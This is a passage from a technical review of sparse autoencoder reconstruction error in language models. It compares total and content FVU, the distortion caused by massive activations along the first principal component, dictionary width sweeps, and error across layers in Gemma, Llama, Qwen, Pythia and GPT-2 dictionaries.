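Delisle and Tan also checked 44 published dictionaries to see how much the problem affects the suites researchers use. They ran the subject models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in 128-token passages. For each dictionary, they used 50,000 activations for calibration and up to 100,000 others to compute total and content FVU. They left out start and end markers for the Gemma and Llama suites and applied OpenAI's normalization to the GPT-2 dictionaries.

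| Suite | Subject model | Dictionaries | Median content-to-total ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 12 | 2.10 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Most of these ratios are close to 1, so the older suites do fairly well on this check. For Llama, leaving out the start marker is enough to avoid the distortion. In a separate test, PC1's share in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 97% to 3% when the first position was excluded. For GPT-2, normalization keeps the ratio low. The same OpenAI dictionary has a ratio of 1.03 on normalized activations but 10.9 on the original ones.

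In Gemma Scope, however, the problem is worse at the middle layer tested in each model than the median indicates. The ratio there is 1.25 for the 2B model and 1.56 for the 9B model, compared with 1.04 to 1.06 at the other layers tested. Total FVU therefore understates the error at the 9B model's middle layer by about a third relative to its other layers.

At any one of these layers, the ratio hardly changes with the width or sparsity of the dictionary. In the 2B model's middle layer, for example, it is 1.246 for all four dictionaries. The approximation predicts this because w₁ is a property of the activations. Comparisons between dictionaries for the same layer therefore remain valid. If content FVU follows the power law A · n^(−α) + B, total FVU follows the same law with A and B both multiplied by 1 − w₁. This leaves the scaling exponent α unchanged but changes the floor, and therefore the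 width needed to reach a given target.

### Leaving out the longest vectors

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Its training data excluded activations with extreme lengths, but the exact cutoff is not public. Delisle and Tan tested six of its Qwen3-8B dictionaries, which are not among the 44. With all tokens included, the median content-to-total ratio was 98.8. They then tried three cutoffs, removing activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. At the early and middle layers tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations, roughly one per 128-token passage, and the ratio fell from 92–220 to about 1.03.

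The total FVU also changed greatly. With 50 active latents and a cutoff of 5 times the median, it fell from 1.02 to 0.24 at layer 7 but rose from 0.23 to 0.33 at layer 18 and from 0.07 to 0.28 at layer 30. Removing less than 1% of tokens moved layer 7 from the worst of the three to the best. The result at layer 30 depended on the cutoff, because a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens there.

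The approximation 1/(1 − w₁) overstates the ratio when the dictionary has not learned to reconstruct PC1, as at layer 7. The FVU there was 1.02, which is worse than predicting the mean, and roughly half of the error lay along PC1. The full decomposition still holds in such cases.

An autoencoder trained with the longest vectors filtered out can describe ordinary tokens, but it cannot replace the activations at every position. In GPT-2, such an autoencoder had a total FVU of 0.093 on ordinary tokens, about the same as the 0.094 of a standard one. On all tokens, its FVU was 3.5, compared with 0.004 for the standard one.

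Dropping the first position doesn't work for every model either. PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance afterwards in Qwen-2.5-7B and 92% in Pythia-1.4B. Llama's 3% also depended on its usual start marker. When the researchers ran Llama without the marker and dropped the first position, PC1 held 91%.

Longer passages also dilute the effect of a first vector with a large norm. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary with about 32,800 latents, going from separate 128-token passages to joined texts of 2,049 tokens reduced PC1's share from 88% to 33%. Total FVU rose about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119, even though content FVU fell slightly, from 0.19 to 0.18.

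### Does PC1 count as content?

The word "content" implies that PC1 carries little information about the text, which seems fair in several models. Classifiers that predicted the topic or sentiment of a text from GPT-2's activations were 80% accurate on average with or without PC1, and 38% accurate with PC1 alone. In Pythia-1.4B, a vector's position along PC1 correlated almost perfectly with its length.

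But PC1 matters for the models' predictions. When Delisle and Tan fixed it at its overall average, the prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Using the average for each token position instead brought GPT-2's loss back to 3.93, so its PC1 encodes little more than token position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, so Qwen also uses variation in PC1 that position does not predict. Content FVU excludes this variation, while total FVU gives PC1 99.9% of the weight. For a model like Qwen, neither metric alone is a good guide to how many latents are needed.

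Where there are no massive activations, PC1 is the direction that varies most and may carry ordinary information, so removing it at layer 0 of Pythia-160M may discard real content. The possible damage is small, because when PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance, the two scores differ by a factor of only about 1.1.

A low content FVU also does not show that the latents mean anything. Benchmarks that try to measure this more directly have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard suite, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The other measures were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers assume.

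The main concern for the GPT-4 series is that massive activations could have produced the apparent effect of model size. OpenAI's normalization makes this less likely, but the evidence that the normalization works comes from two dictionaries at one layer of GPT-2 small. OpenAI also has not published PC1's share for any model in the GPT-4 series.

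## Width sweeps in open models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun their experiment. Public autoencoders for open models offer a partial substitute. Some suites include many widths at a single layer, which shows how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and some cover models of several sizes. Most of these measurements also show that larger models need more latents, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which error score is used and whether the dictionary grows along with the model.

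### The available sweeps

The longest public sweeps come from Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle of the model. They separately trained autoencoders with about a million latents (2²⁰) at these layers and two others in each model. Most other layers have autoencoders of only two widths. Gemma 2 27B has autoencoders of only one width, at three layers.

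Every width was trained on 8 billion tokens except the narrowest (4 billion) and the widest (16 billion), so some of the improvement at either end of the sweep may come from longer training. Among the widths trained on 8 billion tokens, the wider dictionaries are less fully trained. By OpenAI's convergence rates, a dictionary with 524,288 latents needs five to six times as many tokens as one with 32,768.

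Llama Scope has autoencoders of two widths for each layer, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, at one level of sparsity. Error falls from the smaller width to the larger, but two points are too few to determine the three constants of a power law with a floor.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

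The widths are about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, at four layers with the same relative depths in every model (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%).

For GPT-2 small, a public series starts at 768 latents, one for each dimension of the model's activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan ran a shorter sweep at the model's middle layer, with 64 active latents and ten random starting points per width. The median content FVU, which leaves out the dominant direction PC1, fell from 0.176 at 1,536 latents to 0.149 at 3,072 and 0.131 at 6,144.

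The gain shrank with each doubling of width, but so did the share of latents that were live. The number of live latents rose from about 1,530 to 2,860 and then only to 4,850. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the error against the number of live latents was almost the same for both doublings, at −0.27 and −0.25. Some of the diminishing returns in a width sweep can therefore come from latents that rarely or never fire.

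### What each fourfold widening buys

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the Gemma Scope sweep at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, they kept only those after position 200, which left about 247,000 activations. At each width they chose the dictionary with an L0 closest to 60. With W as the width, the fit is:

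FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

The table shows what the formula gives for successive fourfold increases. The last row extrapolates beyond the widest dictionary.

| Width | FVU | Fall from the previous row | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | – | 0.125 |
| 65,536 | 0.267 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| 262,144 | 0.238 | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.208 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

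Quadrupling the number of latents cuts the error above the floor by about 36%, so halving that error takes about nine times as many latents. Reaching an FVU of 0.25 takes about 135,000 latents, 0.22 takes a million, and 0.20 takes 16 million.

The larger of these numbers depend strongly on the floor. With a floor of 0.176 instead of 0.186 and the other constants unchanged, reaching an FVU of 0.20 would take 3 million latents instead of 16 million. Undertraining could make the floor look too high, because it raises the measured FVU of the widest dictionaries and makes the curve seem to level off too early.

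Massive activations probably distort this fit less than other scores for the same model. At the neighboring layer 21, Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.175 and a content FVU of 0.272 for a dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 58. The fit gives 0.251 at that width, much closer to the content score than to the total. A likely reason is that Engels and colleagues left out positions near the start of a passage, where very long vectors tend to occur.

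OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4 allows a rough comparison with Gemma. With 60 active latents, the law's floor is 0.189, almost the same as Gemma's, but its exponent is only −0.19. Halving GPT-4's error above the floor would take about 39 times as many latents. Matching the FVU that Gemma 2 9B reaches with 16,384 latents would take more than a million. This is consistent with larger models needing more latents, but the two experiments also differ in normalization, passage length, type of autoencoder and relative depth, any of which could greatly change the ratio between the two latent counts.

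Widening the dictionary gives similar returns in other open models. The next table uses Delisle and Tan's measurements on Wikipedia text, and its L0 column lists the values for the narrower and the wider dictionary.

| Model and layer | Widths | L0 | Total FVU | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 32K to 128K | 32, 32 | 0.177 to 0.146 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16K to 64K | 61, 60 | 0.124 to 0.113 | 9% |
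| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16K to 64K | 42, 38 | 0.245 to 0.213 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32K to 128K | 32, 35 | 0.371 to 0.318 | 14% |

The fit for Gemma 2 9B gives a 14% reduction from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. These reductions show no trend with model size, whereas OpenAI found that extra latents help larger models less. The table is too crude to contradict that result, because starting widths, training methods and sparsity vary between rows. In the Llama row, for instance, the wider dictionary also uses about 10% more active latents, which accounts for part of its gain.

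### What the remaining error consists of

A wider dictionary can reduce only the error that comes from missing latents. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate this share of the error by testing how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error.

If a dictionary has no latent for some direction, its error includes the activation's component along that direction. That component is a linear function of the activation, so a linear regression can recover it. If the wrong latent fires because two latents overlap, the resulting error appears or disappears abruptly as a score crosses a threshold, and a linear function cannot reproduce it well.

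The researchers fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. They then added the predicted error to the autoencoder's reconstruction and computed the FVU of the sum, which is the nonlinear error. At layer 20, the nonlinear error stayed close to 0.122 at every width while the total FVU kept falling, so all of the improvement came from the linearly predictable part.

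This gives three components:

- Absent features are the part that shrinks with width, which is the error above the fitted floor. It falls from 0.125 with 16,384 latents to 0.033 with a million.
- Linear error is the gap between the floor of 0.186 and the nonlinear error of 0.122. A linear function can predict it, but under the fit it would remain at any width. It comes to 0.064.
- Nonlinear error is the remaining 0.122. Its share of the total grows from 39% with 16,384 latents to 56% with a million.

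If the split is right, missing latents account for only 40% of the error even in the narrowest dictionary in the sweep, and for 15% in the million-latent one. But "absent features" here means whatever part of the error declines along the fitted curve, and nobody has counted the missing features. The percentages also depend on the floor and on the assumption that the nonlinear error stays constant beyond a million latents.

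Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent. The autoencoder's error then consists of features it has not learned, the dense part, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. They suspect the lasting linear error is mostly the dense part and the nonlinear error is mostly these mistakes.

To test this, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew exactly which latents these contained. They removed some latents from the dictionary and added random noise either to the artificial activations, to imitate a dense part, or to the autoencoder's output, to imitate its mistakes. Their estimates tracked the two amounts of noise well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, where its estimate of the nonlinear part changed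 as they removed features when it should have stayed constant. The split therefore works only if real activations resemble the reconstructions more than they resemble random sums.

New autoencoders trained on each part of the error from a 16,384-latent dictionary provide more direct evidence. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the dictionary had not learned.

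The researchers also kept each dictionary fixed and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best combination of latents on each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

A small dictionary's error on a token also predicts a much larger dictionary's error on the same token, so widening the dictionary mostly lowers the errors without changing which tokens have the largest ones. At other layers, the nonlinear error seems to decline somewhat with width, but those layers have too few dictionaries to establish a trend.

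Some limits on what extra latents achieve may come from the training method. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on how well single latents detect known concepts and how selectively researchers can intervene on them. The scores of standard autoencoders largely leveled off between 16,000 and 524,000 latents, while those of the researchers' own method, BeFOND, kept improving. In place of an encoder, BeFOND repeatedly updates the latent activations, so that overlapping latents compete to explain the input.

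At the largest width, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope dictionaries at concept detection after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 billion. These tests measure the quality of latents, not reconstruction error, so they do not refute the fitted floor. But they suggest that a standard dictionary with half a million latents leaves much of its capacity unused.

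### Gemma 2 2B and 9B at the same width

Gemma Scope provides the cleanest comparison between two open models of different sizes because the same team trained both sets of dictionaries in the same way. The table shows 16,384-latent dictionaries from Delisle and Tan's re-evaluation, at similar relative depths in the two models.

| Depth | Model and layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
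| Early | 2B, layer 6 | 76 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| Early | 9B, layer 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Middle | 2B, layer 12 | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
| Middle | 9B, layer 21 | 35 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Middle | 2B, layer 12 | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
| Middle | 9B, layer 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Late | 2B, layer 22 | 72 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Late | 9B, layer 35 | 61 | 0.294 | 0.308 |
| Late | 9B, layer 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |

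The result is clearest in the early layers, where the 9B model has the higher error even though its dictionary uses 50% more active latents, which should lower its error. In the late layers, the gap between 0.248 and 0.294 is partly because the 9B dictionary has fewer active latents. But even with 122 active latents, the 9B model has about the same error as the 2B model with 72.

At the middle layers, the comparison between the 2B and 9B models depends on the score. Total FVU is nearly the same for both models in the sparser pair and lower for the 9B model in the denser pair. Content FVU is higher for the 9B model in both pairs. PC1 makes total FVU understate the error more in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

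The same data allow a rough estimate of how many more latents the 9B model needs. The estimate assumes that FVU is linear in log L0 and that log FVU is linear in log width. Interpolating between the 9B dictionaries with 16,384 and 131,072 latents gives the width at which the 9B model would match the FVU of the 2B model's 16,384-latent dictionary at equal L0.

| Depth | L0 | Extra width by total FVU | Extra width by content FVU |
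|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76 | 3.5 times | 3.3 times |
| Middle | 82 | 0.9 times | 6 times |
| Late | 72 | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |

The 9B model has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 2B model, and most of these estimates are of the same order. However, they are based on only one dictionary for each combination of width and sparsity, and the wider dictionaries may be undertrained, which would make the estimates too high. The wider dictionaries had twice as many training tokens as the narrower ones, but OpenAI's convergence rates imply that they needed three to four times as many.

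At equal width, the 9B model also has a smaller expansion factor than the 2B model, 4.6 instead of 7.1. Matching the 2B model's factor would take 1.56 times as many latents, which is less than every estimate in the table except the one based on total FVU at the middle layer. On this evidence, keeping the expansion factor constant would narrow the gap but not close it.

Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret. The Llama Scope dictionary with 32,768 latents has a total FVU of 0.371 at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 of 32. The 9B Gemma model reaches 0.249 at its middle layer with half as many latents and an L0 of 35. The content scores are close, at 0.378 for Llama and 0.386 for Gemma, so nearly all of the difference in total FVU comes from how much variance lies along PC1. The similarity in content scores could be a coincidence, because the two suites used different training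 text and different types of autoencoder.

### Dictionaries that grow with the activation dimension

Delisle and Tan's own autoencoders for ten models all have an expansion factor of four and 64 active latents. If larger models needed more latents only because their activations have more dimensions, the autoencoders' errors should be about equal across the ten models.

The table gives the results for nine of the models. The "PC1 bypassed" column is for autoencoders trained on activations without PC1. The last column is for a simpler method, adaptive PCA, which uses principal components instead of a learned dictionary and keeps the 64 largest coefficients on each token. Delisle and Tan measured it on a different sample of Wikipedia text from the one used for the other two columns.

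| Model | Activation dimension | Content FVU | PC1 bypassed | Adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.211 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.362 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.304 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.435 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.472 |
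| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.585 |

Within the Pythia family, content FVU rises with each increase in model size, even with proportional autoencoder width. It is 2.5 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, although the largest model's autoencoder has eight times as many latents.

The effect is almost absent in Gemma 2, where the 9B model's content FVU is only 4% higher than the 2B model's. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B would make the most informative comparison because they share a design and differ almost ninefold in size. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the 70B model but published no content FVU for it.

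With PC1 bypassed, models with similar activation dimensions have similar errors, whoever developed them. The errors for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, differ by just over 1%. Overall, error rises with the activation dimension, even though the dictionaries grow in proportion to it.

One possible cause, as in the GPT-4 series, is the fixed number of active latents (k). The 64 active latents equal an eighth of the activation dimension in Pythia-70M but only a sixty-fourth in Pythia-6.9B. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2 small with 3,072 latents, each doubling of k cut content FVU by roughly a fifth to a quarter, from 0.183 at k = 32 to 0.149 at k = 64 and 0.113 at k = 128. The second doubling reduced FVU more than doubling the width did.

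If each doubling of k also cut Pythia-6.9B's content FVU by a fifth, raising k from 64 to 512 would lower it from 0.284 to about 0.145 and close about four fifths of the gap to the smallest model. The rate comes from a much smaller model, so this calculation shows only that the fixed k could explain most of the difference.

The PCA results support this explanation. Adaptive PCA has no overcomplete dictionary whose width could be too small, but its error triples from the smallest Pythia model to the largest and hardly changes between the two Gemma models. On the same sample of text, the autoencoder's error is 55% of the PCA error for Pythia-70M and 44% for Pythia-6.9B, so the autoencoder does slightly better relative to PCA on the larger model. Larger Pythia models seem to spread their variance over more directions, so any method that can use only 64 directions at a time will leave more of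 the variance unexplained.

Undertraining is another possible cause, because all the autoencoders had the same number of training steps. The share of live latents fell from 98% in Pythia-70M to 56% in Pythia-6.9B, and from 81% to 67% between the two Gemma models. Pythia-6.9B therefore had 2.2 live latents per dimension instead of the intended four.

Part of this decline follows from how Delisle and Tan define a live latent, which is one that fires on more than about one token in a thousand. With k fixed at 64, the average latent fires on 3.1% of tokens in a dictionary of 2,048 latents but on only 0.4% in one of 16,384, so more latents in the wider dictionary will miss the cutoff even if they represent something rare and useful.

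The training text also matters. In these experiments, a Gemma 2 2B dictionary trained only on Wikipedia had a content FVU of 0.208 on Wikipedia text with only 9,216 latents. A Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents and a higher L0 scored 0.257 at the neighboring layer, but it had to cover the much broader mix of text used to train Gemma. The two evaluations treat start markers differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a narrower range of text plausibly needs fewer latents. A large model may use more of its capacity on subjects that Wikipedia rarely covers, in which case these experiments would understate the effect of model size.

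### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

The Gemma 3 suite has the best design for comparing models of different sizes. McDougall and colleagues used the same widths at the same relative depths in all five models, and at the four layers with the full sweep they aimed for the same L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Their training penalty pushes each dictionary toward its target L0, which makes it easier to compare models at equal sparsity. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the release in December, so anyone can now measure total and content FVU for models that differ a hundredfold in size.

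Delisle and Tan re-evaluated only the 1-billion-parameter model, but their results show why such a study would need both total and content FVU. At the middle layer, a dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 61 has a total FVU of 0.124. For Gemma 2 2B, interpolating to the same L0 gives 0.223, so the smaller model appears almost twice as easy to reconstruct. The content FVUs, however, are 0.274 and 0.278, which would suggest no effect of model size.

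The tests of Qwen-Scope covered only Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents. With the longest vectors removed, content FVU at layer 18 was 0.337 with k = 50 and 0.283 with k = 100. The value at k = 50 lies between the two middle-layer scores for Gemma 2 9B: 0.386 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 35, and 0.272 with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 58. These two models, similar in size but from different developers, thus have broadly similar content errors at their middle layers, but we cannot tell from one Qwen3 model how the number of latents needed changes within that family.

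## Reconstruction error from layer to layer

Most of the model comparisons so far used middle layers. Early activations largely reflect the current token, and late ones are close to a prediction of the next token. Middle-layer activations are furthest from both, so we might expect them to be the hardest to reconstruct and to need the most latents.

Results from public autoencoders for five open models only partly support this. The middle layer has the highest content FVU of the three tested layers in four of the models, but the lowest in Llama-3.1-8B. The late layer has the highest total FVU in four of the five. The middle layers of the Gemma models also improve least when the dictionary gets wider.

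### Five models at three depths

The numbers come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Delisle and Tan re-evaluated released dictionaries for an early, a middle and a late layer of each model on the same Wikipedia text. The table shows the widest dictionaries they tested and, where there was a choice, those with an L0 closest to 60. Layer numbers start at zero, but relative depth counts from one, so layer 6 of a 26-layer model is the seventh layer, at 27%.

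| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Width | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 27% | 65,536 | 61 | 0.150 | 0.159 |
| | 12 | 50% | 65,536 | 74 | 0.177 | 0.220 |
| | 22 | 88% | 65,536 | 64 | 0.207 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 24% | 131,072 | 49 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| | 21 | 52% | 131,072 | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 |
| | 35 | 86% | 131,072 | 51 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 31% | 65,536 | 57 | 0.050 | 0.106 |
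| | 13 | 54% | 65,536 | 60 | 0.113 | 0.248 |
| | 22 | 88% | 65,536 | 62 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 22% | 131,072 | 35 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| | 16 | 53% | 131,072 | 35 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| | 27 | 88% | 131,072 | 32 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-8B, longest vectors removed | 7 | 22% | 65,536 | 50 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| | 18 | 53% | 65,536 | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| | 30 | 86% | 65,536 | 50 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

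In Gemma 2 9B, total FVU is highest at the late layer, about a quarter above the nearly equal values at the early and middle layers. Content FVU is highest at the middle layer, where it is 51% higher than at the early layer and 17% higher than at the late one. Uneven sparsity can't explain the middle layer's higher content FVU, because its dictionary has the most active latents of the three, which should lower its error.

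In Gemma 2 2B, sparsity does affect the comparison between layers. The middle and late layers have similar content scores, but the middle dictionary uses 74 active latents and the late one 64. Interpolating each layer to an L0 of 60 gives content scores of 0.159 for the early layer, 0.234 for the middle and 0.219 for the late, so the middle layer's score goes from 2% to 7% above the late layer's. By total FVU, the late layer is still the hardest to reconstruct, at 0.210 against 0.188.

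The total FVU of Gemma 3 1B more than triples from the early layer to the late one. Content FVU rises mostly before the middle layer, and by this measure the late layer is slightly easier to reconstruct than the middle one. The two measures differ because PC1 holds a much larger share of the variance at the early and middle layers than at the late one, which lowers their total FVU.

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, with the lowest error by both scores in its middle layer and the highest in its late layer. The late dictionary has slightly fewer active latents, but this explains little of its higher error. In the Gemma 2 dictionaries, using 10% more active latents lowers the error by about 2 to 3%. At that rate, giving Llama's late dictionary as many active latents as the middle one would reduce its total FVU only from 0.360 to about 0.352.

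Qwen3-8B is the only model whose middle layer is the hardest to reconstruct by both scores. The layers rank in the same order with 100 active latents, where content FVU is 0.214, 0.283 and 0.262. But the middle layer is the hardest only when the very long vectors are left out.

### Training noise, settings and text

Each row of the table describes a single autoencoder, but repeated training runs suggest that chance has little effect on the differences between layers. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), eight runs gave an FVU of 0.1128 to 0.1131 at layer 3 of one model and 0.1543 to 0.1559 at layer 4. The gap between these layers is more than 25 times the wider of the two ranges. The five GPT-2 autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained from different random starting points had a content FVU of 0.139, with a standard deviation of 0.0003.

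The training settings may suit some layers better than others, and repeated runs do not rule this out. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate for all of Gemma Scope, and He and colleagues used one for all of Llama Scope. Both teams rescaled the activations so that the same settings would work throughout the model. Before rescaling, the lengths of Gemma 2's activation vectors vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between the parts of a layer. If the middle layers would do better with another learning rate or more training, their errors in the table are too high, but neither team published a test of this.

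Passage length also affects the measured error, because reconstruction is easiest at the start of a passage. The re-evaluation used 128-token passages. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues measured an error close to zero on the first few tokens. The error then rose quickly, and more slowly later in the passage. They found similar curves at other layers, but did not publish the numbers needed to tell whether longer passages raise the error equally at every depth.

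This could change the ranking by total FVU. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the neighboring layer 20 with early tokens excluded, and at the same width it gives an FVU of 0.251. The late layer's FVU is lower, at 0.221, but it would probably also change if early tokens were excluded.

### Where the error peaks

Three layers are too few to locate a peak in reconstruction error. Gemma 2 9B has 11 untested layers between the early and middle layers tested, and 13 between the middle and late ones. A layer in either gap could have a higher error than any of the three.

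Three content scores per model are too few to show where the error peaks. For the four models whose middle layer is hardest by content FVU, a parabola through the scores peaks at a relative depth of 61 to 69%. But there is no reason for the error to follow a parabola, and a curve that rises until 40% and then falls slowly could pass through the same points.

Lieberum and colleagues plotted error against sparsity for roughly evenly spaced layers of both Gemma 2 models and described the performance as varying smoothly. That makes a narrow spike between the tested layers unlikely in Gemma, but it doesn't show whether the peak is at 40% or 65%. Other models may be less smooth. In the eight-run experiment, the error rose by more than a third between layers 3 and 4, so the choice between these two layers could change the conclusion drawn from a comparison.

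One complete sweep of layers does show reconstruction error peaking inside the network, but in a model of patient records rather than language. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses a separate autoencoder for each of the model's ten layers. Each has 3,072 latents, eight times the activation dimension, with 16 active at a time. Reconstruction was nearly perfect at the first layer, worst at the seventh and partly better again by the last. The pattern was the same on two hospital datasets, INSPECT and MIMIC-IV.

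The hardest layer to reconstruct in this study is the seventh of ten, which at 70% of the model's depth is still past the middle. The study reports only explained variance, so changes in PC1's share of the variance from layer to layer could have shifted or created the peak.

Existing autoencoders are enough to measure a full curve for language models, since Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring content FVU at each layer, on the same text and at equal L0, would show where it peaks in each model.

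Such a sweep would need to treat the last layer separately. When He and colleagues applied their Llama dictionaries to a version of the model trained for chat, sparsity and prediction quality stayed stable in every layer except the last. The residual stream there is one rescaling step away from the model's output, so its reconstruction error may be of little use for estimating the error in the layers just before it.

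### Active latents by layer

A layer that is harder to reconstruct can get more active latents per token instead of a wider dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, measurements at two sparsity levels give a rough estimate of how many it would need. The table shows the L0 at which each layer would match the early layer's content FVU, assuming the error keeps falling with L0 at the rate measured between the two dictionaries.

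| Model | Width | Content FVU to match | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 0.180 | 49 | 250 | 133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 0.247 | 50 | 174 | 130 |

By this estimate, the middle layers need about 3.5 to 5 times as many active latents as the early layers, and the late layers need about 2.6 to 2.7 times as many. The middle-layer figures are extrapolations, because the dictionaries measured there had at most 110 active latents for Gemma and 100 for Qwen.

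The estimate also depends on the error measure. Gemma's middle layer would need only about 60 active latents to match the early layer's total FVU, because nearly all of the extra difficulty in reconstructing the middle layer lies outside PC1.

These L0 values were measured on the evaluation text and can differ from those on a dictionary's label. On Wikipedia text, the early-layer dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B activated 6 to 11% more latents than their labels state, and those of the 9B model activated 13 to 18% more. At the middle and late layers, the difference was at most 5%. Matching dictionaries by label would therefore give the early layers extra active latents and make them look slightly easier to reconstruct than they are. An 18% higher L0 lowers the error by about 4%, which is small compared with the differences in content FVU between Gemma's early and middle layers.

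The Llama dictionaries, by contrast, had fewer active latents than their nominal 50, averaging between 29 and 35 on the short Wikipedia passages, depending on the layer and width. He and colleagues trained them with exactly 50 active latents and then replaced this rule with a threshold that gives an average of 50 on the training text. Passage length probably contributes to the gap, since they found that L0 rose from 50 to 55 on documents of about 8,000 tokens.

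This partly explains why Llama's error is higher than the other models'. At Gemma's rate, raising the L0 of the middle layer's wider dictionary from 35 to 50 would lower its total FVU from 0.318 to about 0.29. Differences in L0 would not explain why the middle layer is easier to reconstruct than the other two, because at each width the early dictionary has almost the same L0 as the middle one.

### What a wider dictionary buys at each depth

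Four of the five models have dictionaries of two widths at the same layers, so the gain from additional latents can be compared across layers. The next table shows how much FVU falls when the width increases fourfold.

The Gemma 2 figures are interpolated to an L0 of 60 at both widths. The wider 9B dictionaries are eight times the width of the narrower ones, so their error reductions are scaled down, assuming each doubling of width lowers the error by the same percentage. The second Llama row corrects for the wider dictionaries' higher L0, using the rate at which error changes with L0 in Gemma.

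| Model | Narrower width | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 24% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 27% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 18% | 9% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as measured | 32,768 | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected for L0 | 32,768 | 15% | 12% | 12% |

FVU falls most at the early layer in every model. In the three Gemma models, it falls least at the middle layer, and in Llama it falls about as much at the middle layer as at the late layer. The reductions are almost the same for total and content FVU.

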